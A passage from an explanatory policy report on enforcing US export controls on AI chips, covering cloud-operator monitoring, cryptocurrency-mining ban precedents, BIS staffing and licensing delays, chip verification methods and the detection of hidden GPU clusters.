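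An operator can keep checking its customers, because its billing records show when a customer that claimed to be testing software runs 700 chips continuously for a month. Morrison Foerster recommends logs that show who used the system, when and from where. It also recommends contracts that allow audits, suspension of the service and cooperation with official end-use checks. Greenberg Traurig adds that an operator should compare a customer's promises with its requests and press statements. For example, a customer might announce an advanced model after promising not to develop any.

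Colocation providers see less, because they do not run their tenants' servers, but their electricity meters give a rough idea of how much equipment a tenant is running. An eight-chip H100 server can draw about 10 kilowatts, so 758 chips would draw about a megawatt. Meter readings could therefore reveal that a tenant has far more equipment than it declared, but not who is using it over the network.

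If a cloud company suspends a customer's account five days into a 29-day training run, the customer will have completed about a sixth of the work. The customer may keep a saved copy and continue elsewhere, so suspension works best if other providers learn about it. Providers would need rules for sharing these reports, since a mistaken one could exclude an innocent start-up from the whole industry.

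A case from outside export control shows the speed and limits of this approach. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry, weeks after The Guardian reported that the unit was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft said it had reviewed its own business records without reading the customer's content. It had depended on journalists to discover the problem, and the unit apparently had an alternative, since The Guardian also reported that it planned to move the data to Amazon.

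Cloud companies also have a financial reason not to check their customers too closely. At $2 per chip per hour, 758 H100s bring in about $13 million a year. Greenberg Traurig suggests a contract term that makes a tenant who breaks the law pay the rest of its rent at once. The operator would then lose less by ending the contract. However, the term is worth little if the tenant is a shell company with no money, so the operator would do better to demand a large deposit.

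A government can give data-centre operators more reason to screen their customers by making screening a condition of receiving chips. The January 2026 rule for H200 sales to China does this by restricting remote use by customers from eight countries, including China, Russia and Iran. A cloud company that fails to screen its customers then puts its own chip supply at risk, as well as that of the customer it should have refused.

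### The precedent of cryptocurrency mining

Several governments have already tried to stop data-centre operators from using specialised chips to mine cryptocurrency. Miners run large numbers of machines that compete to solve mathematical puzzles, and earn digital coins such as bitcoin when they succeed. Governments usually restrict mining because the machines use a great deal of electricity.

#### China

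China took the most drastic action. In May 2021 the central government announced a crackdown on bitcoin mining, and provinces ordered mines to close and power companies to disconnect them. In September the government declared mining an industry to be eliminated. Authorities relied mainly on closing mines, cutting off their electricity and raising power prices, which immediately removed operators' income. They also punished officials who protected miners. In 2023 a court in Hangzhou sentenced Xiao Yi, a former Communist Party chief of Fuzhou in Jiangxi province, to life in prison for bribery and for abuse of power that included supporting a mining company.

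The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that China's share of the computing power used to mine bitcoin fell from about 46% in April 2021 to zero in July, then rose to 22% by September. The true share probably never reached zero, because the centre located miners partly by their internet addresses, which miners can disguise. Some miners may have hidden during the summer and become less cautious later. Many others moved their machines abroad, and the US share rose from 17% in April 2021 to 38% in January 2022. Worldwide mining power had recovered by about the end of 2021.

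The ban therefore reduced mining inside China by roughly half but had little lasting effect on the world total. Some mining also continues in China despite the ban. In October 2025 the mining-data company Hashrate Index put China's share of world mining at about 14%, the third largest of any country.

#### Iran

In 2019 Iran began allowing licensed operators to mine cryptocurrency, but they had to pay much more for electricity than ordinary users. In May 2021, during widespread blackouts, President Hassan Rouhani banned all mining for about four months and said that 85% of it was unlicensed. The next month police seized 7,000 mining machines from an abandoned factory in Tehran, their largest haul at the time.

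Unlicensed cryptocurrency mining in Iran survived the ban and later seizures. In 2024 the state power company offered the public a reward of about $20 for each illegal machine they reported. In October 2025 the head of Tehran province's electricity distribution company said that more than 95% of the country's 427,000 active machines had no licence. Miners who avoided the licence also got cheaper power, which helps to explain this. Compute licensing could fail in the same way if lawful operators faced high costs and long delays while unlicensed ones rarely lost their chips.

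#### Malaysia

Malaysia has not banned cryptocurrency mining, but it punishes miners who steal electricity, and in one case losing their machines cost the operators far more than the fines. In July 2021 police in the city of Miri used a steamroller to destroy 1,069 machines worth about 5.3 million ringgit ($1.26 million), which they had seized in raids earlier that year. Six people received fines of up to 8,000 ringgit ($1,900), less than the value of two machines, and prison sentences of up to eight months.

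The electricity thefts continued. Malaysia's energy ministry said in November 2025 that illegal mining at 13,827 sites had cost the national power company about 4.6 billion ringgit since 2020. Losses could reach that total despite hundreds of seizures, because miners can put a few dozen machines in a rented shop and start again.

#### Where the comparison with AI fails

Large AI clusters should be harder to scatter than cryptocurrency mines, because chips training a large model usually need very fast links, while mining machines can work almost independently over an ordinary internet connection. An AI developer that divided 10,000 H100s among 200 sites would lose much of their value for training, though it could still use them to run smaller models.

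Miners are easier to identify, though. Under a complete ban, an inspector who finds a working mining machine has found a violation. An H100 in a Malaysian data centre may be serving a local hospital or a Chinese developer, and it looks the same either way. Electricity meters are also less useful against AI companies, which often pay full price for their power and can have a good reason for using a lot of it.

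The timing of enforcement also matters more for AI than for cryptocurrency mining. Most of the harm governments wanted to prevent was mining's continuing use of electricity, so closing a mine in its second year still prevented further harm, whereas closing a data centre does not undo training that has already finished.

China, Iran and Malaysia were also acting on their own territory, with their own police and power companies. The United States is trying to control operators in countries where it has neither. It could get closer to China's position by persuading host governments to inspect data centres and disconnect those that break the rules. The November rule's threats against countries that tolerate evasion encourage this, but a host government may be slow to cut power to a data centre that brings in tax revenue and jobs.

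## Whether governments can find violations and run a licensing system

A host government can disconnect a data centre for breaking the rules only after somebody detects the violation. Licensing also requires information, because officials have to check whether applications are honest. For US chip rules, most of this work falls to BIS, which also has to do it for every other product covered by the EAR.

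### BIS's staff and budget

BIS's funding roughly doubled between fiscal 2013 and 2024, and its funded positions rose from 403 to 585, according to the Government Accountability Office, or GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Even so, Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that enforcement officials had "more cases and leads than they can handle". The administration has asked for a much larger agency in fiscal 2027.

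| | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole BIS budget | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials overseas | 25 | 65 |

The FY 2027 funding request would give BIS a total of 1,077 positions. The totals come from Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*, and the enforcement figures are Kessler's. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* lists 290 more agents, 57 people to generate leads and prosecute cases, and 38 engineers to advise on licences and testify in criminal trials.

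Congress has been receptive but has not settled the amount. The House Appropriations Committee announced on 13 May that it had approved the House bill by 32 votes to 28 (*Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). The bill contains the full $450 million, according to the committee Democrats' *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary*. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* offers $414.2 million, 8% less than the House bill but still 76% more than in 2026. The government is running on a stopgap measure that lasts until 11 December (Smith, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*, 2026).

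Enforcement funding may grow by less than requested, as it did the previous year. Peters said that the administration had wanted to raise it by 123% for fiscal 2026. It rose by about 40%, from $87 million to $122 million. New agents also need training, and export cases usually take years to develop, so money approved this winter may not produce many indictments before 2029.

### End-use checks

BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, according to Diaz Trade Law's *U.S. Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)*. That is about one check for every 17 licence applications it processed, and the total covers all controlled goods. There were only 11 export control officers abroad in 2025, some of them responsible for several countries, according to an amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026). Kessler's figure of 25 is for 2026 and may include other enforcement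 staff. Congress has also provided for officers in Taiwan and Finland, Gerut reports.

The Commerce Department's inspector general (Commerce OIG, 2026) found in June that officers check less than 1% of the items exported each year to China and Hong Kong. If BIS picked 1% of shipments at random, a smuggler who sent ten would have about a 10% chance of having any of them checked. BIS tries to pick the riskiest shipments, which should raise that chance, but an audit the inspector general published in May found weaknesses in how BIS identifies them.

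The same audit also found that, after visits, inspectors did not submit evidence to their supervisors for review, and that BIS had no detailed procedures for the checks. Some records were at risk of being lost because nobody kept them centrally. Most seriously for reactive enforcement, Commerce OIG (2026) found that BIS specialists did not always open an investigative lead after an unfavourable check. BIS agreed with four of the six recommendations.

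Better record-keeping would cost far less than 290 agents and might raise the chance of punishment by as much. For example, if BIS follows up only half of its unfavourable checks, following up all of them would double the number of investigations without any extra inspections.

### How long licences take

BIS has nine days of the 90-day limit to review an application before passing it to other departments. CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* explains that disagreements go to an Operating Committee and then, if necessary, to an Advisory Committee on Export Policy.

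BIS processed nearly 38,000 applications in fiscal 2023, taking an average of 38 days and approving 85%, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. By 2025 the average had risen to 62 days, although BIS handled about a fifth fewer applications. At those rates, about 5,200 applications would be under review on a typical day, compared with about 4,000 in 2023. Chip licences for allies such as Canada and Japan averaged 76 days in the first half of 2025, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association.

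In a July 2026 letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren blamed BIS's leadership for the delays (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). She cited reports that Kessler was holding up applications to review documents personally, and noted that the Commerce Department had lost about 20% of its staff. However, BIS puts the average processing time for 2024 at 60 days, so nearly all of the increase came before Kessler took over. The 20% figure covers the whole department, and Warren asked in the letter how many people BIS itself had lost.

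The average may still understate the recent delays, because it includes only applications that BIS has finished processing. In a survey by the US-China Business Council (2026), which represents American companies doing business in China, some respondents had applications pending for one to two years. Most said comparable licences had previously taken one to three months. Only 30% thought BIS followed its own procedures and timelines to a great or moderate extent. These companies want faster approvals, which could bias their answers, but a one-year wait is easy to verify.

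If BIS has too few licensing officers, applications wait and the chips stay with the seller, whereas under reactive enforcement a shortage of investigators lets smugglers keep their chips. For a government that mainly wants to stop dangerous buyers, understaffing therefore does less harm under licensing, although lawful buyers have to wait too. This advantage disappears if officials clear the queue by approving applications carelessly, and Kessler says that BIS used to "rubber-stamp" licences even for sensitive technology.

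Licensing officers and exporters also need an up-to-date list of forbidden buyers. BIS added 465 entries to its Entity List in 2023, but according to Warren's letter it added none between 9 October 2025 and late July 2026. It also suspended, for one year, a rule that would have automatically covered companies partly owned by listed ones. A smuggler can register a new company in days, so a list that does not change for nine months misses many of the companies smugglers use.

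### Methods for checking chips and customers

Avellar and Grunewald compare ten ways to verify compliance that governments or companies could introduce within about a year. They rate a method's effectiveness as high if any of three groups would struggle to evade it: state-linked buyers with large budgets, companies using shell firms, and brokers set up to resell chips. A medium rating means a sophisticated offender could evade the method, and a low rating means an offender with moderate resources could. They based the ratings on their own judgement rather than on tests.

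| Method | What an inspector or company does | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document check | Traces sample chips through invoices and shipping records | Low | Not invasive |
| Site inspection | Visits the chips and checks serial numbers | High | Invasive |
| Remote video inspection | Watches the site through fixed cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only |
| Guided video tour | Directs local staff as they carry a camera | Medium | Relatively invasive |
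| Return request | Asks for particular chips at short notice | High | Relatively invasive |
| Delay-based location check | Times a chip's reply to a server | High | Not invasive |
| Enhanced customer check | Investigates a buyer's owners and links | Medium | Not invasive |
| Audit of customer checks | Reviews whether the seller did them properly | Medium | Not invasive |
| Line-of-business check | Compares the declared use with the buyer's business | Low | Not invasive |
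| Compute audit | Adds up the computing a cloud customer used | Medium | Relatively invasive |

#### Documents and site visits

An auditor checks documents by matching the licence against the invoice, the carrier's tracking data and the warehouse's receiving log. This can show that an American company sold directly to a prohibited customer. It works poorly further down the supply chain, because Nvidia's chips often pass through a few large distributors to many small resellers around the world, and any of these companies can forge a document.

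Inspectors on site are harder to fool, but they must know which chips should be there. BIS's records of licences and exports show how many chips a company has received over time, not how many it still has, and the general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. Avellar and Grunewald suggest extending the inventory duty that already applies to "validated end user" data centres, which BIS has approved in advance. They also want inspectors to test whether the machines work, because dummy servers were allegedly used in the Super Micro case. The high rating for site inspections therefore seems generous unless inspectors take such precautions.

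#### Video inspections

Inspecting by video avoids travel but makes deception easier, because software can now generate convincing live video of a server room. Fixed cameras can have a cryptographic identity, like the chips, and can film one another to reveal tampering. In a guided video tour, the auditor can make unpredictable requests, such as to open a particular rack or hold up a code.

Cameras in declared Malaysian data centres would not help inspectors find undeclared ones. Nuclear inspectors, who use similar cameras, have faced the same problem. The International Atomic Energy Agency relied heavily on inspections of particular facilities in the 1980s and failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme. It later began drawing on a wider range of information about each country.

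#### Short-notice return requests

BIS could choose chips at random by serial number and give their owners 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby American embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff would examine the chips and send them back. A late or missing chip would prompt an investigation.

Random choice makes a small number of requests surprisingly powerful. If an owner has diverted a share *d* of its chips, the chance that *n* requests include at least one missing chip is roughly

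*1 − (1 − d)ⁿ*

If a company had secretly sold 100 of its 1,000 H100s, 22 requests would catch it about 90% of the time. If it had sold half of them, four requests would catch it about 94% of the time. The same odds apply when an inspector checks a random sample of serial numbers on site.

Nobody yet uses return requests to enforce export controls. BIS would need a register of chips and their owners, and embassies would need secure storage and people who can spot a copied serial number. Avellar and Grunewald propose starting in a few places where the risk of diversion is high, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. They also suggest requiring owners to use an established courier, because 48 hours is long enough to fly a chip back from Shenzhen to Singapore. An owner who had diverted thousands of chips could occasionally fly one back, but would need someone in China ready to remove the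 right chip at any time.

#### Customer checks

Sellers already collect basic information about their customers. For high-risk orders, an enhanced check would also identify the buyer's real owners, executives and subsidiaries, and compare them with US sanctions and export lists. Commercial software can do much of this, but it misses links that are not in its data. The check is mainly useful before a sale, because an honest buyer can still resell the chips later.

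Comparing a customer's declared use of chips with its business is a cheap but weak check. It should flag a small biology laboratory that orders 5,000 H100s, but a smuggler can pass it by buying or creating a company with a plausible need for that many chips.

#### Compute audits

A compute audit estimates how many operations each cloud customer has performed:

*operations = peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × seconds of use × number of chips*

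A customer using 757 H100s at 40% of their peak 16-bit rate for 30 days would perform about 7.8 × 10²³ operations. A provider that cannot measure that percentage has to assume one, and assuming 50% would raise the estimate to about 9.7 × 10²³. Billing records therefore give a good idea of the scale, but a customer near a legal limit could dispute whether it had crossed it.

Avellar and Grunewald's analysis predates the November 2026 rule on remote access, which limits the chips' combined TPP. An auditor checking compliance with that rule would mainly need to know how many chips served restricted customers at the same time. The operation count would matter for a limit on training, such as the EU's reporting threshold. Either kind of audit would miss a customer that divided its work among several providers, unless the providers shared information as banks do to detect fraud.

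### Who could do the checking

#### Accredited private auditors

BIS could accredit private companies to carry out most of these checks, and exporters could pay for them as a condition of selling chips. The number of checks could then grow with chip sales instead of with BIS's budget. No such system exists yet, but Grunewald and a colleague, Onni Aarne, set out the idea in a separate proposal in March 2026.

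An auditor paid by the company it inspects has a reason to overlook problems. Suppose it earns $2 million a year from a client and would lose $10 million of business if BIS caught it approving a false inventory. If it cared only about money, it would approve the inventory unless it thought the chance of being caught was above 20%. BIS would therefore have to repeat a fair number of the inspections itself, or assign auditors to companies so that clients could not pick lenient ones. It would still need good inspectors, though fewer than if it did every inspection itself.

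#### Rewards for whistleblowers

Informants can reveal diversions that inspectors would not think to look for, as the tip about the New Jersey warehouse did. In July 2025 the Senate Appropriations Committee urged BIS to pay people who report illegal exports of AI chips, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Panel Backs BIS Whistleblower Program, Eyes BIS Budget Increase* (2025). A year later, Representative Julie Johnson questioned Kessler about BIS's lack of whistleblower protections, according to her office's *Johnson in Committee* (2026).

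Paying informants a share of the fine works well when the offender is a large company, but badly when it is a shell company that cannot pay the fine. Offering a share of the value of any chips recovered would give a warehouse worker a reason to report such a company before the chips are shipped. More tips would also add work for investigators who already have more leads than they can pursue, so rewards would work best if BIS received at least some of the staff it has asked for.

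#### Intelligence analysts

*To Win the AI Race, Bolster Export Control Enforcement With Intelligence* (Chung, 2025) argues that US enforcement mostly punishes violations and should do more to prevent them. Chung, a former intelligence officer, proposes placing about ten analysts from agencies such as the CIA and the National Security Agency inside BIS, which receives much of its intelligence through one-off emails, calls and briefings. Analysts working there every day could map smuggling routes, find the owners of shell companies and warn licensing officers before they approve a sale.

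Treasury specialists could add information about payments. They might spot unusual transfers from China, like those that helped fund the Operation Gatekeeper purchases, before any chips move. BIS could then put a suspicious buyer on its Unverified List, which names foreign companies whose legitimacy it cannot confirm.

The plan is cheap and, according to Chung, needs only agreements between the agencies. Its main risk is that chip companies may share less with BIS if they think spies will read their commercial secrets. Chung suggests keeping company reports separate from intelligence work and having inspectors general monitor the arrangement.

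Chung also recognises that the Commerce Department has to promote exports as well as restrict them. This dual role may limit the plan more than a shortage of analysts. Warren's letter cites a Reuters report that the government had held off listing more than 100 companies already flagged as security risks. Ten analysts could flag many more companies, but the government would still have to decide to list them.

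### Finding hidden clusters

The methods above mostly start from a known chip, customer or building. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) consider an international agreement that must also find undeclared clusters. They divide enforcement into three tasks: preventing violations at monitored sites, making sure all new chips go to those sites, and finding existing chips elsewhere. They conclude that finding hidden chips is the first task to fail as the compute needed for a violation falls.

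In the largest public attempt to locate AI chips, the research organisation Epoch AI used permits, company documents and satellite images to find the sites of only about 3 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, or 15%. It could trace 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to a mixture of small and unknown owners. Epoch AI looked only for large, visible sites, so governments should be able to locate more than 15%.

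Koopmanschap and Barten think further research could trace most of those 4.5 million chips, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. That number would be a rough upper limit on the size of the largest possible hidden cluster. The limit is not very reassuring, since a million chips could also supply 100 clusters of 10,000.

#### Why small clusters are hard to see

Satellite images reveal data centres mainly through their cooling equipment. A cluster of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, nearly all of which becomes heat, and fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of large towers beside a building this small stands out. Smaller clusters are harder to spot because they can use the same cooling equipment as ordinary businesses.

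| Cluster | Power | Cooling visible from outside | Time to 10²⁵ operations | Time to 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant | 29 days | 3 days |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and hotels | Nearly 10 months | 29 days |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | 8 years | Nearly 10 months |

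The times assume that the chips run at 40% of their peak 16-bit rate. How easily satellites can find a violation depends heavily on how much compute it requires. If a dangerous model takes 10²⁵ operations, a developer who wants to finish within a month needs a cluster that satellites can usually find. If better training methods reduce that to 10²⁴, the developer needs only a tenth as many chips, and satellites will probably miss them.

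Electricity records are also less useful for finding small data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, few enough that inspectors could plausibly visit them all. Between 10,000 and 30,000 exceed 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary commercial customers use about that much power. Even a 10-megawatt load does not identify an AI cluster, because cryptocurrency mines, factories and hospital campuses can have similar loads. Smaller sites also have fewer employees who could report violations.

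Clusters are even harder to find when their owners try to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret site with 100,000 H100s would be difficult but not impossible to conceal.

#### Consequences for fines and export controls

Fines deter less as the chance of detection falls. If the owners of a hidden 100-chip cluster expected to gain $3 million and had a 5% chance of being punished, the fine would have to be $60 million to deter them, which most such owners could not pay. Reactive enforcement therefore suits limits that only large clusters can break, and becomes unreliable when 100 or 1,000 chips are enough to break a limit.

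The November 2026 rule already applies to quantities of chips that are hard to detect by satellite, since its limit of about 758 H100s corresponds to roughly a megawatt, a tenth of the size that satellites reliably find. Even at larger sites, satellites cannot show who is renting the chips, so BIS has to learn that from operators' records, inspections and informants.

#### Tracking chips from the factory

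Keeping track of chips is easier than finding them after they have been lost, because so few companies make them. TSMC manufactures almost all the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Three companies make that memory, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could record each chip when TSMC made it and follow it through testing, packaging and installation in a monitored data centre. If a factory refused to allow this, the parties to the agreement would halt its production.

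Registering every new chip would make the search for hidden clusters a one-time task, because inspectors would only have to look for chips made earlier. The register would also help with small quantities. It would show that 100 chips were missing even if the container that held them looked like any other. Chips could still be stolen, and theft would matter more if a thief needed only a few.

For a government choosing between the two approaches, this favours spending early on proactive tracking. Each year without a register adds to the number of chips that investigators may later have to find. The United States could start with Nvidia's exports, but it could not make Chinese factories take part without an agreement with China.

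#### Assumptions behind the result

The 10-megawatt figure is uncertain because it comes from a single test of software that recognises data centres in satellite images. The software found every site above 10 megawatts and missed every site below, but the test included only four of the smaller sites. Intelligence agencies may already be able to find smaller clusters by combining satellite images with intercepted messages and human sources.

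Koopmanschap and Barten also count only specialised AI chips. If a developer could train a dangerous model on ordinary gaming processors, a register of AI chips would miss it. They examine what is technically possible and leave out legal and commercial obstacles, how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, and what would happen after inspectors found a violation.

The most important assumption is that governments can build the monitoring and tracking systems that the other two tasks require. If they can't, finding hidden clusters won't be the first task to fail. Under today's export controls, hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of servers have allegedly reached China after lawful sales, so control over new chips is already failing even for clusters large enough for a satellite to see easily.
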